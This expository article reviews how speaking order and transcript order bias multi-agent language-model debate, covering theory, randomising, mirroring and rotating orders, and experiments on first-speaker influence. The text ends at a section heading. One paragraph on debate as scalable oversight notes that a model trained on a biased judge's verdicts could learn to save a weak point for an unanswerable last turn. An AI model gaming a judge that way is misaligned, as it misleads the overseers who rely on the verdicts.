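# Turn-order advantages in multi-agent debate: randomising who speaks when and varying how the transcript is shown

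## How order enters a debate between language models

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting one answer out of several language models. Each model answers the same question, reads what the others wrote and revises its own answer, usually over a few rounds. At the end the models vote, or a separate judge picks the result. Researchers mostly use it to catch mistakes that a single model would leave uncorrected. In related AI safety work on supervision, two strong models argue, and a weaker model or a person who could not have answered the question alone decides between them.

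In a debate between language models, one model may have to speak first, and the messages have to appear in some order in the text that the models read. Both the speaking order and the order in the text can change who wins, though neither has anything to do with whose argument is better.

In this literature, an agent is one running copy of a model with its own prompt. An agent reads a message when the program running the debate pastes the message into that agent's prompt. A round is one pass in which every agent speaks once.

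*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of debate between language models that later papers still follow. Several copies of a model first answer independently. The program then pastes the other agents' replies into each agent's prompt and instructs it to update its response in light of them, repeating this for as many rounds as the experimenter chooses. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) gives a formal description in which each agent in round *t* receives the question and the other agents' responses from the previous round, and the majority answer after the last round wins.

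Researchers have no agreed definition of debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, collected several conflicting definitions. Some require a common answer at the end, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. Of the 151 debate designs in those studies, about 52% leave the decision to the group, most often by majority vote, and about 39% leave it to a judge.

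Designs also differ in when agents can read each other's messages. In a sequential debate, the agents speak one at a time, and each can read what the others said before its turn. In a simultaneous debate, all agents write each round without seeing the others' messages from that round, as in the procedure of Du and colleagues. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built both versions into *ChatEval*, a system whose agents discuss the quality of chatbot answers. They added the simultaneous version to cancel the effect of speaking order. Motger and colleagues found sequential turns in 42.4% of designs, simultaneous turns in 47.0%, and a mix of the two in 8.0%.

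### Six turns, three agents

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) uses a typical protocol for sequential debate. Three agents speak in a fixed order, each reads all earlier messages, including its own, and a majority vote over the last round decides the outcome. The debates run for four rounds, but two are enough to show the pattern. Below, A1 is agent A's message in round one, A2 is its message in round two, and so on.

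| Turn | Message | Already in the speaker's prompt | Later messages by other agents that can draw on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | the question only | B1, C1, B2, C2 |
| 2 | B1 | A1 | C1, A2, C2 |
| 3 | C1 | A1, B1 | A2, B2 |
| 4 | A2 | A1, B1, C1 | B2, C2 |
| 5 | B2 | A1, B1, C1, A2 | C2 |
| 6 | C2 | A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 | none |

Only A1 is an independent answer, because every later message comes from an agent that has already read another agent's reasoning. Over the two rounds, the other agents read A's messages six times, B's four times and C's twice. A reads the others' messages twice, B four times and C six times. Running the same two rounds simultaneously removes this imbalance, because every agent writes its first answer alone and reads one message from each of the other two before writing its second.

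Speaking order can affect the answer to a sum that Du and colleagues use as an illustration. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. Suppose A forgets to double the emeralds and answers 455. B would have got 595 on its own, but it now starts from A's worked solution. B may spot the error, as debate is meant to allow, or it may go along with it. If it goes along, C sees two matching solutions, and B appears to have checked A's work when it has only repeated the mistake. If C agrees too, A sees both other agents confirm its answer by turn 4 and has little reason to check it again.

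How long an early message stays in view depends on the protocol. Xu and colleagues keep the whole history in the prompt, so A1 is still there at turn 6. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, each agent sees only the other agents' responses from the previous round. A1 therefore drops out of the others' prompts after one round, though any effect it had on their answers remains.

### What a seat can be worth

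The table describes speaking order, which is the order in which agents produce their messages. This order determines what each agent can know when it writes. The first agent answers without help, but the others all see its answer as they reason. Motger and colleagues describe the risk as anchoring, where an early contribution sets the starting point for later reasoning. The last agent has the most material to borrow from, correct or attack. Xu and colleagues stress that changing the speaking order changes the messages themselves, because later agents respond to what earlier agents wrote.

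Presentation order, as distinct from speaking order, is the order in which finished messages appear in the text that an agent or a judge reads. A language model may weigh the same passage differently depending on where it appears in the prompt. A primacy effect is extra weight given to what the model reads first, and a recency effect is extra weight given to what it reads last. If A's opening answer sways the group, the result may look like primacy, but the cause could just as well be that B and C read A's answer before forming their own views. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the first or the last position is better.

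Simultaneous debate does not by itself balance the order in which agents' replies are shown. In the pseudocode of *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), all agents write, and then the program joins their replies from agent 1 to agent *n* and appends the result to the prompt for the next round, so agent 1's reply always comes first. Leaving out each agent's own reply, as Du and colleagues do, does not balance the order either. With three agents and replies in numerical order, agent 1's reply comes first for both of its readers, agent 3's comes last for both, and agent 2's comes first for one and last for the other.

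Order also determines who gets the last word, a message that no opponent can answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) has an example that shows its value, though the paper uses it to make a different point. Two agents, Alice and Bob, argue before a human judge about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate ended with Alice's objection, Alaska would look right, but Bob's reply makes Bali look right. In the paper's scheme, the debate continues until one agent believes it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A debate with a fixed number of turns may stop well before that.

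When the agents vote, speaking last gives C a different advantage. No agent reads C2, so it can't persuade any of them, but C votes after reading everyone else's final answer. A had to settle on its own at turn 4, before B and C had given theirs.

An ordinary transcript puts the oldest message at the top, so the agent that spoke with the least information appears first and the agent with the last word appears at the bottom. If a judge keeps siding with the last speaker, a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the cause was the extra knowledge, the place on the page or the missing rebuttal. Separating these causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Printing the vacation debate with the newest message first moves Bob's line about expedited passports to the top, but it is still a reply to Alice's objection and still unanswered. If Alice and Bob instead write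 at the same time, neither can respond to the other's statement from that round, but one statement must still appear above the other.

### Joint answers and judged sides

Everything so far applies to two rather different activities that are both called "debate". In joint-answer debate, the agents work on the same question and may change their minds. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a typical instruction, which asks each agent to treat the others' solutions as additional advice and to update its reasoning. In judged debate, two sides defend opposing answers and try to persuade a third party. The rules in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tell each debater that its goal is to win. The judge in that paper reads the full transcript but cannot see the background text that the question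 is about.

Judged debates can also be simultaneous or sequential. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) distinguishes a simultaneous style, in which Alice and Bob see each other's arguments only from previous rounds, from a sequential one, in which Alice goes first and Bob can read her argument before he writes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, chose simultaneous rounds for debates about short stories that the judge could not read. The prompts still presented the arguments in a particular order. Each debater saw a transcript with its own arguments first, and the researchers had model judges decide every debate twice, once with the debaters' order swapped.

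In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), an affirmative and a negative side speak in a fixed order before a judge, although the prompt gives the objective as finding the correct answer. After every round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution. The negative side speaks second, so it always has the last word before that decision.

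In a joint-answer debate, a seat advantage means that the group's answer drifts towards the initial view of the agent in that seat. This may improve accuracy if the strongest model has the favoured seat, but it reduces accuracy if the weakest one does. When the agents are identical copies of one model, the seat cannot favour a better model, and a vote of three is weaker evidence than it seems because one sample has disproportionately influenced the other two.

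In a judged debate, any advantage one side gets from its position puts the other side at a disadvantage. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how often the side defending the correct answer has the favoured position. If it always does, the judge will seem more accurate than it is. If it does half the time, the advantage will make some verdicts right that would have been wrong and others wrong that would have been right, so the average accuracy may conceal how many verdicts depended on position.

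Part of the later speaker's advantage in a judged debate is deliberate, which makes it awkward to remove. The proposal of Irving and colleagues relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a debater has to read a statement before refuting it. They write a two-move debate as ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement, *y* is Bob's and *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. If Bob speaks first, the formula becomes ∀*y* ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), and Alice needs only an answer to what he has said, which is never harder and often easier. Irving and colleagues accordingly warned that their design could give the first mover a significant advantage or disadvantage.

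Turn order matters most when the judge's verdict is used to train the debaters. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. Copies of a model argue against each other, and the judge's decision serves as the reward. If the judge favours whoever spoke last, training reinforces what the last speaker wrote, whether or not it was the better argument, and a model could learn to hold back a weak point until nobody can reply to it. Because human judging is expensive, the proposal also allows for a second model trained to predict the judge's decisions, and that model would learn the same bias. After training, the system can answer without running a debate. It would still have any habits it learned from the turn order, but there would be no transcript to show where they came from.

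Du and colleagues suggested that joint-answer debates could generate training data for the models that take part, and *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* builds its method on that idea. Models can then be trained on answers that won because of the speaking order. Yet Motger and colleagues found that studies of sequential debate rarely control or report that order, so readers usually cannot tell how much a published result depends on who went first.

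## What theory says randomising and reversing can guarantee

The most direct theoretical result on turn order comes from a toy model of judged debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) works out what two flawless debaters would do in front of a judge with limited patience, and how much the result would depend on who argues second.

### The last mover in a feature debate

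In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The question is the value of a function *f* of that list, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters can see the whole list, while the judge knows only how probable each possible list is. The debaters give their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same time. A random draw decides who argues first, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The model leaves out lying, on the grounds that an opponent could point to the lie and the judge could check it.

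The judge's final estimate is the average value of *f* over all the lists that fit the revealed features. Debater 1's score is the estimate's distance from *a*₂ minus its distance from *a*₁, and debater 2's score is the negative of that. The debater with the higher answer therefore wants to raise the estimate, and the other wants to lower it.

With best play, the estimate ends at a low value *L* if the second debater pushes it down, and at a high value *H* if the second debater pushes it up. *L* is never above *H*, because seeing the opponent's move before choosing never hurts a debater. (This is the numerical counterpart of swapping the quantifiers in Irving and colleagues' two-move debate.) Kovařík and Carey call the gap between the two values δ. They prove that when the order is random, the best answers are exactly those between *L* and *H*. They also prove that if both debaters give such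 answers, the one who argues second gains |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, which can be as large as δ.

Suppose *L* is 0.3 and *H* is 0.7, so δ is 0.4, and the debaters answer 0.4 and 0.6. If the debater defending 0.6 argues second, the estimate ends at 0.7, and that debater scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the debater defending 0.4 argues second, the estimate ends at 0.3, and that debater also scores 0.2. Either way, the first debater loses 0.2. The model adopts the answer with the higher score, so the second debater's answer wins whenever the two answers differ. The random draw that decides who argues second therefore also decides the answer.

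The same gap limits how accurate the debate can be. Any answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally good for a debater, so an accuracy guarantee has to allow for the worst of them. If the true value is 0.5, the worst answers are off by 0.2, which is δ/2. If the true value is 0.3, a debater can answer 0.7 and be off by 0.4. The worst-case error is at least δ/2 whatever the true value is. When the true value is 0.5, both debaters might answer 0.5, but the scoring doesn't reward that more than any other answer in the range.

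Kovařík and Carey draw from this the heuristic that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order of argument makes a large difference to the debaters' scores. In their most extreme example, the debaters argue over whether an odd or even number of features in some large set equal 1. All of the features equal 1, but the judge thinks each one is almost certainly 0, so every newly revealed 1 flips the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. The last debater can get whichever verdict it wants by revealing either another 1 to flip the verdict or an irrelevant feature to leave it unchanged. Here *L* is close to 0 and *H* is close to 1.

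The heuristic doesn't work in the other direction, because an answer that stays the same when the order is reversed can still be wrong. Suppose the question is whether *N* + 1 particular features all equal 1, and they do. A debater with *N* turns can't reveal them all, and its opponent can spend every turn on something irrelevant. If the judge thinks each feature could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that an unseen one is exactly 1 is zero. The judge's estimate therefore ends at 0 whoever goes first, although the correct answer is 1.

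Order also makes no difference when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as in a list of pros and cons. Independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. Suppose three arguments for a claim are worth 3, 2 and 1 on that scale, and two against it are worth 2 and 1. The judge starts undecided, and each debater has two turns, which it uses for its two strongest arguments. The total is 5 − 3 = 2 in either order, or a probability of about 88%. All five arguments together would give 3, or about 95%. The result is a modest error that a reversal test would again not detect.

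With a random draw, the second debater still wins, but each debater's expected gain is zero when both answers lie between *L* and *H*. Kovařík and Carey note that under a fixed order, the debater who always argues second would toss a coin between *L* and *H*, the two most extreme defensible answers. In the example, it would answer 0.3 or 0.7 and gain 0.2 on average. Randomising the order removes this reward for extreme answers but does not add one for accuracy.

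All of this assumes a judge who gives evidence the same weight wherever it appears. Kovařík and Carey concede that real debates might favour the first mover instead, through anchoring and framing. With language models, Xu and colleagues measured a first-speaker advantage in joint-answer debates, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports an advantage for the second debater in judged ones. Even among ideal debaters, the better position can vary. D’Agostino and Seidmann (2020) modelled two-round debates resembling common-law trials and found that litigants never prefer to present first when they can call the same witnesses. They sometimes do when their witnesses differ, because going first commits them to a line of argument. The same may apply to debaters that hold different documents.

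### A fresh draw every round

Drawing a new random speaking order before each round is appealing because nobody needs to know which position is best. We can calculate how evenly this shares out the positions.

With *n* agents, an agent's position in any one round is equally likely to be 1, 2 and so on up to *n*. Its mean is (*n* + 1)/2 and its variance is (*n*² − 1)/12. Averaging over *R* independent rounds divides the variance by *R*, so an agent's mean position over the whole debate has variance

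(*n*² − 1) / (12*R*).

For three agents and four rounds, the variance of an agent's average position is 8/48, or 1/6, so the average typically lands about 0.4 of a place from the middle. That is half the spread of a single round. The spread shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth of a place would take 67 rounds, whereas debates between language models usually last a few.

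The draw is also less even than averages make it look. A given agent has a 2/3 chance of not speaking last in a single round, so its chance of never speaking last in four rounds is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The chance that at least one of the three agents never speaks last is 5/9. Only 90 of the 1,296 possible sequences of four orders, about 7%, give all three agents the same average position.

When each round's speaking order is drawn independently, the same agent can close one round and open the next. With three agents, this happens at each boundary between rounds with probability 1/3. A four-round debate has three boundaries, so the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%. In a joint-answer debate, the agent then has nothing new to respond to in its second message, and in a judged debate, one side gets a double-length turn.

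A designer could prevent double turns by redrawing the order whenever the last speaker of one round comes up first in the next. Each agent would still be equally likely to get each position overall, but positions would be spread less evenly within a debate because late speakers would tend to stay late. With three agents, one that had just spoken last could only speak second or last in the next round. Over four rounds, the typical deviation in an agent's average position would rise from about 0.41 to 0.53 of a place.

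### Fair on average and fair in one debate

Drawing the speaking order at random gives every agent the same chance of getting the better position, but only one agent gets it. Economists who study fair division call a procedure *ex ante* fair if it is fair in expectation, and *ex post* fair if the result it produces is fair. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) gives a simple example in which a coin toss decides which of two people gets an indivisible object they both want. The toss is fair *ex ante* because their chances are equal, but not *ex post* because one of them gets nothing.

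A better-designed lottery over speaking orders probably can't improve a guarantee that has to hold for every result the lottery can produce. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves that randomising does not improve guarantees of this kind in its model of dividing goods. The same reasoning applies to debate, because each result of the lottery is itself a speaking order. If every order gives some agent the last word, every result of the lottery does too. Randomising can still make very lopsided orders rare. In a four-round debate between three agents, with the order redrawn each round, the same agent speaks last every time in only 1 debate in 27.

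Penalty shootouts in football show the difference. A coin toss settles who kicks first or who gets to choose, so the teams have equal chances before it. Yet *A comparison of penalty shootout designs in soccer* (2018) collects several datasets in which the team kicking first wins more often, including 60.6% of 1,001 shootouts in one and 54.86% of 1,635 in another. A smaller set of 252 French shootouts showed no advantage. If the advantage is real, the toss shares it out evenly over many shootouts, but one team still has it in each shootout.

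The standard a debate should meet depends on how its result will be used. Suppose two equally good models debate 400 times and whoever speaks second wins 60% of the time. If the order is random, each model's share of second turns will typically be within 2.5 percentage points of one half, which changes its expected win rate by at most half a percentage point. Speaking order therefore has almost no effect on how the models rank. But randomising doesn't help someone who wants the answer to a single question, because speaking second in that debate still raises a model's chance of winning from 40% to 60%.

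Averaging over debates also assumes that one debate doesn't affect the next. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) simulated groups whose members remember how well the others did. Members who spoke early had more influence in the current discussion, but those who first spoke late gained influence over the long run, because they had heard the other estimates before giving their own and so looked more accurate. Agents that keep a memory between debates could build up reputations in the same way. Randomising the order would stop the same agent from gaining this advantage every time.

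### The opening that later draws cannot undo

The first round's opening message is the debate's only independent answer, and shuffling the speaking order in rounds two, three and four can't change that. The variance formula doesn't account for this because it treats every round alike.

Economic models of herding show how a group may lose the private information of those who speak later. In the standard version, agents announce a choice one after another, and each has a private clue that is more likely to be right than wrong. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) describes the first three choices: the first agent reports its own clue, the second does the same even if the two clues conflict, and the third does best to follow them if they agree, whatever its own clue suggests. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines an information cascade as the point at which an agent's decision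 no longer depends on its private clue. From then on, later agents learn nothing new from its choice.

When three agents reason this well, the cascade doesn't change the majority vote, because the third agent ignores its clue only when the other two already form a majority. If each clue is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, the same as if each agent had answered alone.

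The group becomes less accurate when the second agent defers too easily to the first. Suppose B adopts A's answer whenever they disagree, and C adopts the answer they share. The group's answer is then always A's, and its accuracy falls to 70%. If B defers in half of their disagreements, accuracy is 74.2%. These figures are illustrative, and the gap between them would be narrower for copies of one model, which often make the same mistakes.

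If B and C agreed with A in the first round, whoever speaks first in a shuffled second round reads three matching answers. B and C can still change their answers, but they can no longer answer independently of A. Randomising the first round's order lets each agent speak first in a third of debates on average, but each debate still has only one independent answer. Getting three requires all the agents to answer simultaneously in the first round, before seeing each other's answers.

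A designer who knows something about the agents might prefer to choose the order. Ottaviani (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, studied committees whose members want to appear well informed, and found that members may suppress what they know under any given order. When their expertise differs, choosing the order well draws out more information, though not all of it. The common rule that the least expert should speak first isn't always best. A random order treats the agents equally but gives up the extra information a well-chosen order would have drawn out.

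### Forwards, then backwards

Mirroring uses a fixed plan rather than chance. The agents speak in one order in the first round and in the reverse order in the second, so the sequence for three agents is 1 2 3 / 3 2 1. If the six turns are numbered in order, agent 1 has turns 1 and 6, agent 2 has turns 2 and 5, and agent 3 has turns 3 and 4, so each agent's turn numbers add up to 7. With *n* agents, agent *i* has turns *i* and 2*n* + 1 − *i*, which always add up to 2*n* + 1. If a message's weight rises or falls by the same amount with every turn, each agent's messages therefore have exactly the same total weight in every debate, not just on average over many.

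The guarantee holds only if that condition is met. The table compares mirroring with repeating the same order under three sets of weights, all invented for illustration.

| Weight of turns 1 to 6 | Agents' totals, same order twice (1 2 3 / 1 2 3) | Agents' totals, mirrored (1 2 3 / 3 2 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise: 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 5, 7, 9 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Both ends weigh most: 3 2 1 1 2 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 4, 2 |
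| Steep fall: 32 16 8 4 2 1 | 36, 18, 9 | 33, 18, 12 |

When the first and last turns carry the most weight, mirroring the order is less fair than repeating it. Mirroring gives agent 1 both of those turns and leaves agent 3 with the two weakest, while repeating the order gives every agent the same total. When the weight falls steeply, mirroring helps a little, but agent 1's total is still almost three times agent 3's. A mirrored debate therefore also needs to assign seats at random. With the middle set of weights, random assignment gives every agent an expected total of 4, though the totals in any one debate are still 6, 4 and 2.

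The same arithmetic applies when a program shows a finished transcript in chronological order (oldest message first) and then in reverse-chronological order (newest first). Reversal swaps the first and last messages, but if the number of messages is odd, the middle one stays in place. If readers neglect the middle of a text, reversal won't correct for that. It also doesn't remove what a later speaker learned from an earlier one, as the vacation debate showed.

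Psychologists call the mirrored plan ABBA counterbalancing and use it to keep practice and fatigue from distorting comparisons between tasks. McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* recommends a fresh random order for each block of tasks instead when these effects are not linear or when participants can anticipate what comes next. Similarly, in a judged debate, a debater that expects the last word can save a weak point for it. Drawing each round's order only when that round begins hides who will speak last until the final round, when the last speaker can still work it out if it knows the number of rounds.

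For two debaters and four rounds, the longer order AB / BA / BA / AB also balances some curved weights. A gets turns 1, 4, 6 and 7, and B gets turns 2, 3, 5 and 8. Both sets add up to 18 and their squares both add up to 102, so the two sides balance for any weight that follows a straight line or a parabola, including one that is high at both ends. Running ABBA twice doesn't balance parabolic weights, because the squares add up to 106 for A and 98 for B.

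The eight turns are the start of the Thue–Morse sequence, which grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with A and B swapped. *Fair Duels after a False Start* (2026) describes Cooper and Dutle's result that the same sequence emerges from a duel between two poor shots when a rule corrects the imbalance between them at every step. No plan of this kind balances every possible set of weights, because if only the last message counts, its author has the whole advantage.

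### Rotation and the order of neighbours

Rotation moves each agent through every position in turn. If three agents speak in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each goes first, second and last once. The three orders can be used in successive rounds or in separate debates on the same question. Unlike mirroring, rotation balances any effect that depends only on position within the round. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) applies such a rotation to language-model agents planning a group trip.

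When the three orders are successive rounds of one debate, they do not fully balance the speakers' positions. A speaks first in the debate, B speaks last, and C does neither. The direction of rotation also matters. In ABC, BCA, CAB, no one speaks twice in a row, but in ABC, CAB, BCA, someone does at each boundary between rounds, because C closes the first round and opens the second, and B closes the second and opens the third.

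Rotation also doesn't change which agent directly follows which. Within a round, B directly follows only A, C only B, and A only C. If A tends to make confident mistakes and B tends to adopt whatever it has just read, rotation keeps putting B directly after A, which is the harmful order. Rotation also fails to balance who speaks earlier when the agents aren't necessarily adjacent. A speaks before B in two of the three orders, B before C in two, and C before A in two.

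Using all six orders, by adding ACB, BAC and CBA, solves both problems. Across the six, each agent speaks in each position twice, directly after each of the others twice, and earlier than each of the others in three. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran three-agent debates in all six orders.

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, worked out how many orders such a balance needs in experiments where one treatment may still be acting when the next begins. Balancing the immediate predecessors of *n* treatments takes *n* orders when *n* is even and 2*n* when it is odd. Three agents therefore need all six possible orders, but four agents need only four of the possible 24. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA as one set that works. Each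 agent occupies every position once and directly follows every other agent once. Because the set consists of two orders and their reversals, each agent also speaks before each of the others in exactly half the orders.

Balancing six presentation orders takes one debate read six times, but balancing six speaking orders takes six separate debates, because the messages change when the speakers move. The six answers may differ, so the designer also needs a way to combine them. Running all six debates and taking a vote gives every agent the same set of seats on that question, whereas a random draw does so only on average. But in each debate, only the first speaker answers without seeing another agent's message. If an early mistake by any agent usually sways the group, all six debates can suffer from it. Balancing the seats doesn't prevent this, and only ensures that each agent speaks early equally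 often.

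## Experiments that change who speaks first

If an agent's place in the speaking order gives it an advantage, changing that place should change the outcome even when the models, questions and instructions stay the same. Xu and colleagues tested this with their four-round protocol on teams of one strong agent and two weak ones. Every team debated each question twice, once with the strong agent speaking first in every round and once with it speaking last.

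The two weak agents were copies of the same model. Five models took the weak role (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B) and two took the strong one (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash), which makes ten teams. The questions came from four multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). Each supplied 200 questions, except GPQA Diamond, which has 198. Pairing every team with every test gives 40 cells, each comparing the two orders on the same questions.

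### Influence and accuracy

Accuracy alone would not show who had swayed whom, so Xu and colleagues also measured influence, the share of initial disagreements that end with a given side's starting answer. They began by having each model answer every question alone. Let *s* be the strong model's solo answer, *w* the weak model's solo answer and *f* the final answer of the debate. A question counts only if *s* and *w* differ and *f* matches one of them. Over those questions,

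strong agent's influence = (number with *f* = *s*) / (number with *f* = *s* or *f* = *w*),

and the weak side has the remainder. About 45% of questions qualified, or roughly 90 in a set of 200. If the group ended with the strong model's answer on 54 of those 90, the strong agent's influence would be 60%.

The formula uses solo answers because only the opening message of a debate is independent, so for an agent that speaks last, it tracks an answer the others may never see. Influence also doesn't depend on which answer is correct, and it excludes debates that end on a third answer, even a correct one.

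| Test | Strong agent's influence when first | Strong agent's influence when last | Team accuracy, strong agent first | Team accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
| Average | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

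The strong agent had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 cells, by an average of 21.01 percentage points. The largest drop came when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SuperGPQA, where the strong agent's influence fell from 80% to 22% when it moved from first to last. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 cells, lower in eight and the same in two, with an average gain of 2.34 points.

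A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions means that roughly 9% of all debates switched to the strong agent's answer when it spoke first. Accuracy rose by only about a quarter of that, partly because some switches replaced one wrong answer with another and some replaced a right answer from the weak agent with a wrong one. Answering alone, the strong models averaged 62.32% and the weak ones 41.29%, a gap that comes entirely from questions on which they disagree. If order had affected a random selection of those questions, accuracy should have risen by about four points. Order therefore seems to matter most on questions where the strong model has less of an advantage over the weak one than usual, perhaps because a model is easiest to sway when it is unsure.

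Xu and colleagues call the result a first-speaker bias, but their design changes two things at once. When the strong agent speaks last, it loses the opening and also reads two messages from copies of a single model before giving its first answer. Those messages will usually agree, so the strong agent starts out facing a majority. Placing the strong agent in the middle would help separate the two causes, because it would have read only one message. The experiment has no such order and no team of three equal agents, so it measures the disadvantage of speaking after a weaker pair rather than the general advantage of speaking first.

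### How much better the strong agent is

The strong model loses influence when it speaks last, but it loses less when the capability gap is wider. This gap is the strong model's solo accuracy minus the weak model's on the same test. Using a regression that allows for differences between teams and tests, Xu and colleagues found that each extra point of gap went with 0.90 points more influence for the strong model when it spoke last and about 0.52 when it spoke first. The penalty for speaking last therefore shrinks by about 0.39 points for every point of gap. It is 21 points at the average gap, about 17 when the gap is ten points wider and about 25 when it is ten points narrower. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern for accuracy.

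A much better model may be able to persuade the others whatever the speaking order, but the limit of 100% on influence could by itself narrow the difference for very strong agents. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash had 96.25% influence over GPT-4o mini when it spoke first and 83.12% when it spoke last, a difference of 13 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 72.60% and 36.11%, a difference of more than 36 points. The two effects are nearly equal when expressed as odds: speaking first multiplied the odds of prevailing by 5.2 in the first team and 4.7 in the second. This is only one comparison on one test, but it suggests that order may matter more for a very strong agent than the percentages imply.

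### Making the last speaker less agreeable

To fix the problem, Xu and colleagues kept the strong agent in last place and changed its behaviour rather than the order. They used prompts based on agreeableness, the personality trait of readily accommodating others. In the low-agreeableness prompt, they told the agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". In the high-agreeableness prompt, they told it to accommodate the others and favour compromise. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the same order with no personality prompt.

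| Personality prompt (strong agent always last) | Change in strong agent's influence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

Prompting the strong agent to be less agreeable recovered almost half of the influence it had lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. For example, one debate asked what determines the dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a gear to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the shaft's diameter when it answered alone. In the debate, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the key's thickness. Without a personality prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted their answer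 at once and never mentioned the shaft, and the group kept the wrong answer to the end. With the low-agreeableness prompt, it chose the shaft's diameter and objected that the key's thickness follows from that diameter, and both weak agents switched to its answer in the second round.

The strong agent has the most influence in the last row of the table, but the accuracy gain there is only half as large, probably because the weak agents were sometimes right. Even with the strong agent last, the unprompted teams scored 66.43%, four points more than the strong model on its own. If a team always adopted the strong model's solo answer, the strong agent would have 100% influence and the team would score about 62%. Telling the weak agents to accommodate probably makes them drop correct answers along with wrong ones.

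Resisting the other agents is also worthwhile only if the resisting agent tends to be right. On SuperGPQA, the low-agreeableness prompt raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 points in teams led by Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 1.1 points in teams led by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the strongest agent speak first gave slightly higher accuracy (68.78%) than the prompt did (68.08%), so a designer who knows which agent is strongest could do that instead. Otherwise, the designer would have to give every agent the same prompt, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

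The prompt's exact effect is also uncertain. The researchers ran the same experiment with extraversion and found that telling the strong agent to be assertive lowered its influence by 3.04 points, while telling it to be reserved lowered it by 4.14. The weak side lost almost four points under either instruction. The unprompted agents received no personality text, not even a neutral version, so some of these losses may come from adding any personality description. If so, the low-agreeableness instruction has a larger effect than the measured 9.55 points. But the researchers also tried a shorter prompt with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash that named the trait without explaining how to behave. A less agreeable strong agent gave the best accuracy of the eight personality settings, at 74.17%, but the same team averaged 74.43% with no personality prompt.

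The experiment also has two narrower limits. All the questions were multiple-choice, so a group either picks an agent's answer or doesn't, whereas a joint plan or essay can include something from every agent. Xu and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time. This reduces random variation in the comparison, but it leaves no estimate of how often a team's answer would normally change by chance when the speaking order stays the same.

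The experiment also doesn't include a random order. If a coin toss picked one of the two orders for each debate, average accuracy would be about 67.6%, the midpoint of the two results. Redrawing the order every round would produce different conversations, whose outcomes can't be predicted from this average.

### Arguments, dilemmas and politics

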